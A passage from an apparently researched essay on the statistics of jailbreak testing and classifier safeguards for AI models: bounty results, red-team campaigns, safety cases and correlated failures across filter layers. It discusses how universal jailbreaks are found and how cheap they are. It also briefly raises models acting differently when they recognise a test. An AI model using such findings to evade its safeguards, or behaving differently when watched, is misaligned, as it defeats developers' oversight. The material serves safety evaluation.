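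|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system (cascade with a probe) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If testers should find λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance that they find exactly k is

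e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The reasoning is the same as for the Clopper-Pearson interval. For the production system, the upper end is λ = 5.57, where the chance of finding at most one vulnerability is 2.5%. The lower end is λ = 0.025, where the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%. Dividing both by 0.198 million queries gives an interval of 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries.

All four intervals overlap widely. The production system's rate is just over a quarter of the first system's, but a difference this large could easily be chance. If the two systems were equally easy to break, each of their 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system's test, because that test accounted for 22% of their combined queries. The chance that at most one would turn up there, which is the one-sided p-value, is about 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real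 difference of this size, Anthropic would have needed roughly 800,000 queries on each system, four times as many as the production system received.

Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. All three use exchange classifiers, which read the prompt and response together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design (one-sided p ≈ 0.045). This modestly supports the new design, but the p-value overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after the counts were known.

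The tests also differed in ways the counts don't capture. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The higher maximum reward and added guidance probably made these systems look worse than they would have under the old rules. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for narrower attacks, which may have discouraged some reports.

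The times to discovery are harder to interpret. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found one for the other two systems. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and the production system's single vulnerability took 30.

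These times cover only the participants who succeeded. Dividing all participants' hours by the number of vulnerabilities found gives a more useful figure. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, so the best estimate is one per 1,736 hours. The 95% interval runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

### Why a query isn't a trial

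Even these intervals are too narrow, because one tester's queries, like benchmark prompts written from one template, are not independent. Participants sent the production system about 114 queries an hour, and a tester learns something from every refusal. Discoveries can also cluster. If vulnerabilities were always found in pairs, the variance of the counts would double and the intervals would be about 40% wider.

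Kaur therefore argues that evaluators should count each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred queries, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting individual queries as trials.

Counting campaigns produces small samples. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 14%. But a campaign by a skilled tester is a much harder test than a single prompt, so each failed campaign can provide far more evidence.

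A testing campaign may find no misses because the system is strong or because the tester is weak, so the strength of the evidence depends on the tester. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators can run the same procedure on a positive control, a system they already know to be vulnerable. Medical laboratories similarly check that a test can detect a virus by running it on a sample known to contain the virus.

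Kaur's measure of evidence uses two success rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, which the positive control helps to estimate, and let q₀ be the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n failed campaigns, the evidence favours the safe system by

[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ to 1

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign favours the safe system by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team informative. If q₀ were 0.85, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 0.1, because the testers would break safe systems almost as often as unsafe ones.

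Both rates are hard to estimate. If testers break the positive control in 9 out of 10 campaigns, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. At that value, a failed campaign favours the hypothesis that the system is safe by 2.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

### A search that worked on two models out of four

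A comparison by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, shows how a positive control works. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the organisation ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

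The search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The zeros would mean little on their own, but the results for Grok and Gemini show that the search can find such jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a figure of $24 for Grok's weakest domain. For the other two models, FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200. If $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, that claim is slightly too strong, because the rule of three then gives a 95% lower bound of only about $4,700 on the average cost. This bound is still 17 times the figure for Gemini.

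However, GPT-5.6 Sol had universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in its system card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found some in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but AI Frontiers also describes a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and states that a model with no failures "has not been certified secure."

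The controls in this comparison were much easier to break than the systems being tested. They showed that the search could find easy gaps, but not how often it would find difficult ones. A better control for a strong stack would be a similar stack with a known gap that took experts days to find. Anthropic's older system, with 13 known vulnerabilities, comes fairly close. At the rate testers found vulnerabilities in that system, they would have found an average of 3.7 in the production system's 198,000 queries, but they found one.

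### Experts and automated search

Anthropic's results depend heavily on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 569,000 queries are therefore evidence of what participants could do under the programme's rules, but a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

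Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. A model using the jailbreak completed 83% of the tasks with the safeguards' blocking turned off and 10% with it turned on. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the model completed none.

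The final zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, so it shows that the fix worked, not that other attacks would fail. The UK institute's testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the same model. They had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback on the classifiers' verdicts. Even so, anyone who saw only the 700,000 GPU-hours would probably have overestimated how hard the system was to break. GPU-hours can't be converted into expert hours, and a large number of either is reassuring only if that kind of search is good at finding the gaps that matter.

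### How safety cases turn effort into risk

Discovery time alone doesn't show whether a system is safe enough. Thirty hours of work might deter someone who is just curious but not someone who has planned an attack for months. Clymer and colleagues connect discovery time to risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit in a particular setting. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

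First, specialists write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Each red-team member then tries to get the model to answer them, which gives a curve of the total requests that member has fulfilled against hours spent. A grader scores each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards.

Account bans require a separate test, since the red team would get little done if the developer kept banning its members. The developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves, extrapolates them and uses the result in a formula for expected harm per year:

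expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. Safeguards shift p(t) to larger t. The risk due to the AI system is the expected harm with the safeguarded system minus the expected harm if the system didn't exist.

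In the earlier example of this model, an attacker needed 20 days to get 100 answers, and safeguards added another 60 days. Suppose an attacker needs all 100 answers to succeed, and half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days. Then 63% would persist until day 20 without safeguards, and 16% would persist until day 80 with them, so the safeguards cut the number of attackers who get all the answers by a factor of four.

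The result depends heavily on how patient the attackers are. If half of them gave up every 10 days, the same 60-day delay would cut the number by a factor of 64. If half gave up every 60 days, the factor would be only two. The red team can measure the delay, but the estimate of patience comes from surveying specialists, and there are few observations to check it against. The estimate of risk can be very uncertain even when effort is measured precisely.

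The safety case also depends on what the developer promises to do after release. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps testing throughout deployment, updates its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks, and restricts access if it can't bring a rising risk under control within a month.

### Does effort measure anything stable?

The hours it takes to find a miss depend on the testers' skill, pay, tools and choice of requests, as well as on the system itself. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a red-teamer says that some of the latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, depending on the company. Some kinds of request take closer to 10 minutes, because companies focus most of their effort on protecting a small set of dangerous topics.

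Pay affects how far testers go as well as whether they take part. Anthropic's first programme paid participants as soon as they obtained answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and the company acknowledges that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive.

Clymer and colleagues respond that a test doesn't need to reproduce the attackers exactly if it errs on the side of caution. The developer should hire people who are better at breaking safeguards than the attackers it worries about, pay them for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The team should have at least as much money and information as an attacker would, including access to jailbreaks sold on black markets. If such a team needs 60 days, a novice will probably need longer. This argument is convincing for novices but not for well-funded groups, which may have better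 people than the developer can hire.

A second objection is that measurements go out of date as AI improves, because attackers can use AI models to search for gaps. OpenAI now does this with GPT-Red, a model trained by playing against itself to discover new attacks. A system that took a skilled person 30 hours to break in January might take an AI agent much less time by December, even if the system hadn't changed.

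Defences also improve, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

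Comparisons like the institute's are more reliable than absolute figures if the same team uses the same tools on both systems. Successes are also more informative than failures. A team that breaks a system in six hours has shown that six hours of its work is enough, but when a team fails after 1,000 hours, a better one may still succeed in a day.

The hardest problem for this approach is that attackers can share what they find. Suppose 1,000 people each spend two hours a week trying to break the production system and are as effective as Anthropic's participants, who found one vulnerability in 1,736 hours. Together, they would find one about every six days. Once somebody posts it online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. How long one tester takes to find a vulnerability then matters less than how quickly the developer notices the attack and blocks it.

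The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe prepares for this by paying for reports of jailbreaks, and by buying jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. Fixing a problem still takes time, and Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, or that an attacker could cause before the developer can respond.

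## The case that very low miss rates cannot be shown by testing

Some researchers, drawing on work in software engineering, doubt that any feasible amount of testing can show that a failure rate is extremely low. By the early 1990s, computers were helping to fly airliners and protect nuclear reactors, and airliners had to meet the one-in-a-billion safety target mentioned earlier. Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate that low for complex software before putting it to use.

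Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the test would take. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

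Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be good enough for a flight computer, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Common faults show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, after a developer patches the jailbreaks that its red team finds, the remaining ones are probably harder to find.

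Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. At ten tests a second, a tester would need 16 days to check a system that gets one input a month. Classifiers are also fast, so the time it takes to run them seldom limits testing. But a tester also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. For filters, the tester must find the harmful items as well.

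### What a clean test predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long run without failures implies about future reliability. They measured the run in hours of operation, but the argument is easier to follow with test items.

Suppose a tester knows nothing about a filter and treats every miss rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being what someone believes before seeing the data. For a given p, the chance of n items without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

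∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of 2n items without a miss is 1 / (2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n items are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

The chance of getting through another stretch of the same length is 52% for n = 10 and 50.02% for n = 1,000, and it stays at about one half however long the test.

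After a test of n items with no misses, the chance of no misses in the next m items is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 3,000 items with no misses, that chance is 91% for the next 300 items but only 9% for the next 30,000. To be 99% confident that a future stretch will have no misses, a tester needs a clean test about 99 times as long as that stretch. If a large service received 100,000 harmful requests a day, it would receive 3,000 in 43 minutes, and a clean test of 3,000 items would imply only a 3% chance of a full day without a miss.

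This agrees with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% after 3,000 items with no misses. A filter with that miss rate would miss about three of the next 3,000.

One objection is that the uniform prior assumes too much ignorance about the filter. It implies an average miss rate of 50% before the first test, and most developers could justify a better guess. The half-count prior from the section on simulation, which favours rates close to 0 or 1, raises the chance of another clean stretch of equal length from 50% to 71%, but gives 30% for a stretch ten times as long. Littlewood and Strigini accept that how to represent ignorance is debatable, but they point out that what a test can show falls several orders of magnitude short of what a critical system needs.

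A much stronger prior would close the gap, but then the test would add almost nothing to the tester's confidence. For example, if a tester starts out believing that the filter has even odds of handling 999,000 harmful items without a miss, then after 1,000 tests with no misses, the formula gives even odds of handling the next 1,000,000.

### Kaur's limit on benchmarks

Kaur applies similar reasoning to AI benchmarks and asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that a system's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean run on n prompts is more likely if the lower rate is true, by a factor of

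[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ ≈ e^(np/2)

Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds in favour of the lower rate. The odds double when np/2 reaches ln 2, or 0.693. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark can double the odds only if the harm's rate, p, is at least 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a clean result using the whole budget multiplies the odds by 1.65, and at 1 in a million by only 1.05.

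A doubling is also a modest standard. Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the odds to change by a factor of 100. This takes 9,204 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%, far more than any suite in Kaur's audit contains.

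The theorem assumes that trials are roughly independent and that the rule for scoring a response as harmful stays fixed. A stricter rule that also counted borderline answers would raise the measured rate, possibly above the limit. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular harm is below the limit, because the true rates for the most dangerous categories are largely unknown. The theorem also applies only to tests that find no harmful outputs. A single reproducible harmful output proves that the system can produce it.

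Kaur says the result would fail if testers who adapt their attacks could find rare failures with effort that grows more slowly than 1/p. Yang and colleagues showed that importance sampling does this for some simple events in a model's own output, but nobody has done it for the range of harmful requests that people might send to a filter. Kaur suspects that adaptive testing could even make matters worse, because if a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout, a thousand results may reveal little beyond that strategy.

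### Content of a kind that the test doesn't contain

Everything so far assumes that the test items are random draws from what the filter will face. Suppose instead that a filter misses 1% of familiar harmful content and 90% of some unfamiliar kind, such as requests in a code that its developers have never seen. If u is the share of harmful content that is unfamiliar, then

overall miss rate = 0.01 × (1 − u) + 0.9 × u

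| Unfamiliar share of harmful content | Overall miss rate | Expected misses in a test of 1,000 familiar items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 10 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 10 |
| 20% | 18.8% | 10 |

The test result is the same in every row because the test set contains only kinds of content that its builders knew about. Ten misses in 1,000 give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, and the true rate is above that interval once the unfamiliar share exceeds about 1%. A larger test would only narrow the interval around the miss rate for familiar content. An extreme value forecast has the same weakness because it extrapolates from the tail of the queries in the test. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test sets no upper limit on the harm rate in different traffic unless the tester assumes some link between the test and that traffic.

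Whether a filter achieves a very low miss rate depends almost entirely on the share of harmful items that are unfamiliar. Even if the filter caught every familiar item, an overall miss rate of 0.01% would require the unfamiliar share to be below about 1 in 9,000. Showing that would take a random sample of about 27,000 harmful items with no unfamiliar ones among them, nearly as many as the 29,956 needed to show the miss rate directly.

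### Estimating how much is still unseen

A tester can estimate the unfamiliar share from a random sample, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the war. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that appear exactly once:

chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / items in the sample

Suppose reviewers sort 2,000 harmful items into families of similar attacks, and 40 of the families contain a single item. If we removed one item at random, there would be a 40 in 2,000 chance, or 2%, that its family no longer appeared in the sample. If we treat the removed item as the next one to arrive, we can estimate that about 2% of new items should belong to a family that isn't in the sample. Because of chance variation, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 3%.

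If 2% of items come from attack families that no reviewer has seen, and the filter misses 90% of those items and 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 2.8%. The unseen families account for 1.8 points of that. The 90% is a guess and could be too high, since a good classifier may recognise some new attacks that resemble old ones.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a family. If they treat every new wording as a separate family, there may be 400 single-item families instead of 40, and the estimate rises to 20%. The estimate is also meaningful only for a sample of real traffic, because the number of single-item families in a written test set reflects how many variations the writer chose to include.

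Attackers who adapt create a bigger problem. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next item comes from the same source as the last 2,000, in the same proportions. That may be roughly true of people who ask harmful questions without trying to evade the filter. But an attacker who is blocked looks for a family that the filter doesn't recognize, so the chance that a successful attacker's next item belongs to an unseen family could be close to 100%. The mix can also change quickly. If someone posts a new method online and it soon makes up 30% of harmful requests, a filter that misses 90% of those and 1% of everything else has an overall miss rate of about 28%, which tests on the 2,000 older items would not have predicted.

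### Starting from a modest belief

Engineers who accept these limits have looked for claims they can still defend. In one approach, conservative Bayesian inference, they ask an expert for only one or two beliefs about a system and assume the worst about everything the expert didn't specify.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give an example. An expert is 99% sure that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, a demand being one occasion when the program has to act. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 99% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1% chance that the program always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

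0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.05%

The 1% doubt accounts for almost all of it. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) applies the same arithmetic to aircraft. If 90% of newly certified airliner models had an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% had one in every 100, a passenger on a new model would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that risk figures should include this kind of doubt, and give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong a pre-release assessment can be.

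A short test reduces the doubt quickly. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a program that always fails, leaving a failure rate of about 2% as the worst remaining possibility. The chance of failure on the next demand falls from 1.05% to 0.057%. But further clean tests can never bring it below 0.05%, the expert's original 1 in 2,000, because the worst case puts all of the expert's 99% confidence at exactly that value.

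Bishop and colleagues found one way to get below this floor. If the expert thinks the program may have no faults, tests without failures can make the expert almost certain that it has none. That assumption could be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have checked formally, but not for a classifier, which will almost certainly miss something.

More cautious assumptions require more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free trials it takes to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000) and assumed the worst case within each range, which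 raised the number to 46,861. They also note that even slight correlation between failures can change such results significantly.

Stronger prior beliefs reduce the amount of testing needed, but only to a limited extent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, 2022), a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars are as safe as the average American driver. The conservative method reduces this to 69 million, but only for someone who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. Salako and Muhammad concede that prior beliefs will strongly influence the conclusion for extremely reliable systems.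 Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument in 1993.

### Tests that reveal more per trial

Kaur's own answer to the limit is to use better tests, such as the expert campaigns described in the previous section. If testers break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, three unsuccessful campaigns would change the odds by a factor of 729, more than the 100 the regulator needed.

This is a good argument against ever-larger benchmarks, but it doesn't give a miss rate. The three campaigns are evidence that this kind of tester can't break the system. The evidence is that strong only if both percentages hold for the real system, which may have a weakness unlike any in the systems that testers used to estimate those percentages.

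Cheap computing has weakened the 1993 argument in one respect. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a short retrospective, notes that fast simulation now allows much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, though others often credit them with one. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test setup and the verdicts are reliable. A developer can have a language model write a million harmful prompts overnight. If the model never writes the kind of prompt the filter misses, the million prompts are no better as evidence than the 1,000 familiar items in the example above.

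### Releasing in stages

If a test can only support claims about a similar amount of future use, a developer can release a system gradually and use the results of each stage to justify the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how quickly such a release could expand for self-driving cars. If the developer is 80% sure that the accident rate is very low and wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage, that stage can be three times as long as all the accident-free driving so far. For example, one car could drive for a month, followed by three cars for another month.

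Growth uses up this margin quickly. With a factor of 5, one clean year supports the next five if the fleet stays constant, but only about the next year and five months if new cars join at a steady rate from the start. An AI developer whose traffic grew tenfold would use up a five-month margin in two weeks.

Using the method means accepting a known risk at every stage, here a 10% chance of an accident. That may be tolerable for a car crash but not for a harm that could kill thousands of people. The method also depends on people noticing failures. Crashes are hard to overlook, but most of a filter's misses go unreported, so a month with no known misses may still have had some.

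Early users may also differ from later ones, and attackers may wait until a system is worth attacking. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* examines how much clean driving in one setting can add to confidence in a car's safety in another. In its 2026 example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting support 84% confidence in the car's safety. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to 90%, but adding even more barely raises it further.

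Frequent updates cause a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Daily classifier updates, like those in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, are a sensible defence against attackers, but each update makes earlier test results a little less relevant.

### Evidence other than testing

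Developers can also cite how they built a system as evidence that it is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini found that several arguments of this kind each support only modest claims. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and an assessor starts with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product also succeeds is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. The remaining 8% is far too much doubt to support a claim of one failure in a million. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but nobody has a formal specification of harmful content for a filter to match.

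Testing can't confirm the very low rates that the formula for independent layers predicts when layers are combined, as Butler and Finelli explain. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if two programs failed together once in 100,000 hours, there would still be a 92% chance of no joint failure in a year-long test, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs failed independently.

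The remaining option is to set a weaker reliability requirement for the software. In the early 1990s, the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally required that its protection software fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a second, simpler protection system built from hardware. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. Such testing is feasible because 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence.

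An AI developer could do something similar by relying less on its filters and more on access controls and account bans. The developer would then concede the sceptics' main point by giving up on showing that the filters have a very low miss rate. The approach also works only if the other safeguards stop the requests that the filters miss.

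## Whether layers miss the same content

A developer who relies on other safeguards to stop what the filters miss assumes that the layers don't all miss the same requests. Anyone who multiplies the layers' miss rates makes a similar assumption. The resulting error can be large, depending on how much the layers' misses overlap.

### The formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be two layers' miss rates on the same harmful items, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one layer tells us nothing about the other. If r is positive, an item that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the other. Then

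joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation. For each layer, an item scores 1 if the layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. The covariance of the two layers' scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation for a layer with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

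For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09:

| r | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on items that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. With r = 0.3, two layers that each miss 1% have a joint miss rate of 0.31%, which is 31 times the product of their miss rates. For layers that each miss 0.1%, it is about 300 times the product. At such low rates, the joint miss rate is roughly r times the single-layer rate, so cutting both layers' miss rates tenfold cuts the joint rate only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the layers missed independently.

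Two limits on the joint miss rate hold however the layers' misses are related. It can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, as in the simulation example, and it can't be below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or below zero if that is negative. Layers that miss 70% and 60% must miss at least 30% of the items in common, because the two rates add up to 130%. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose using a limit of this kind to bound the safety of layered AI agents without assuming independence. For good filters, though, the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit shows little more than that adding a second layer doesn't raise the miss rate.

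The limits also restrict r. If one layer misses 1% of items and another misses 20%, r can't be higher than 0.20. At that value, every item that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds nothing, even though a correlation of 0.2 sounds mild.

In a cascade, where either stage can let an item through, overlapping misses lower the overall miss rate, which is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate if both rates are measured on all harmful items. For two stages that each miss 10%, a correlation of r = 0.6 lowers the overall rate from the 19% calculated earlier to 13.6%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two components that each fail 5% of the time and have a correlation of about 0.3. Compared with independence, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to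 8.33% and raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%.

With three or more layers, the correlation of every pair doesn't determine how often all the layers miss the same content. Li constructs two cases in which three components each fail half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. All three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other. For a more realistic example, suppose that three layers each miss 10% and that every pair misses exactly 1% together, as independent layers would. By Li's limits, all three could still miss anywhere from 0 to 1% together. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1%, but at the 1% limit the third layer catches nothing that gets past the other two.

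### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

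Six versions never failed, another 17 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the remaining four on more than 99%. But on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of this happening even once in a million inputs would have been less than one in 10 billion, even at the highest failure rates compatible with these figures. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, quotes the conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level." Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

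The students seem to have struggled with the same parts of the problem, since they gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the students worked would probably not have reduced the shared failures much.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a mathematical explanation. In terms of filters, it goes as follows. Imagine all the filters that a developer might have built using a given method, and let d be the share of them that would miss a particular item. Two filters picked at random from this collection both miss that item with probability d². Averaging over all harmful items gives

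joint miss rate = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The average of d is the ordinary miss rate, so its square is the joint miss rate found by multiplying the two filters' miss rates. The variance is positive whenever some items are harder than others, so filters built in the same way then miss more together than that product, even if their developers never communicated.

For example, suppose that 90% of harmful items are easy, with a miss rate of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a miss rate of 55%. The overall miss rate is 10%. Two filters miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which corresponds to r = 0.25. Three filters miss 1.7%, instead of the 0.1% predicted under independence. Nearly all the items that get past the first two filters are hard, so the third misses about half of them. The earlier example of plain and disguised requests worked the same way. The analyst knew which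 items were hard in that example, but in this model the effect is the same whether or not anyone knows.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulties, and the covariance between them replaces the variance:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of d₁ and d₂

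Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. If 10% of items are also hard for the second filter in the example, but none of them are the items that are hard for the first, the joint miss rate is 0.75%, which is lower than the product. This is the theoretical case for combining filters that work in different ways, and it suggests that two similar classifiers from different companies may be less useful than they appear.

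Li studied a system that used language models to classify network attacks in two stages, and found some evidence that the stages missed the same items. Their errors were about as correlated when the stages used two different models as when both used the same one. This suggests that the correlation comes from hard items rather than from flaws specific to one model.

### Yang's test of rules and judges

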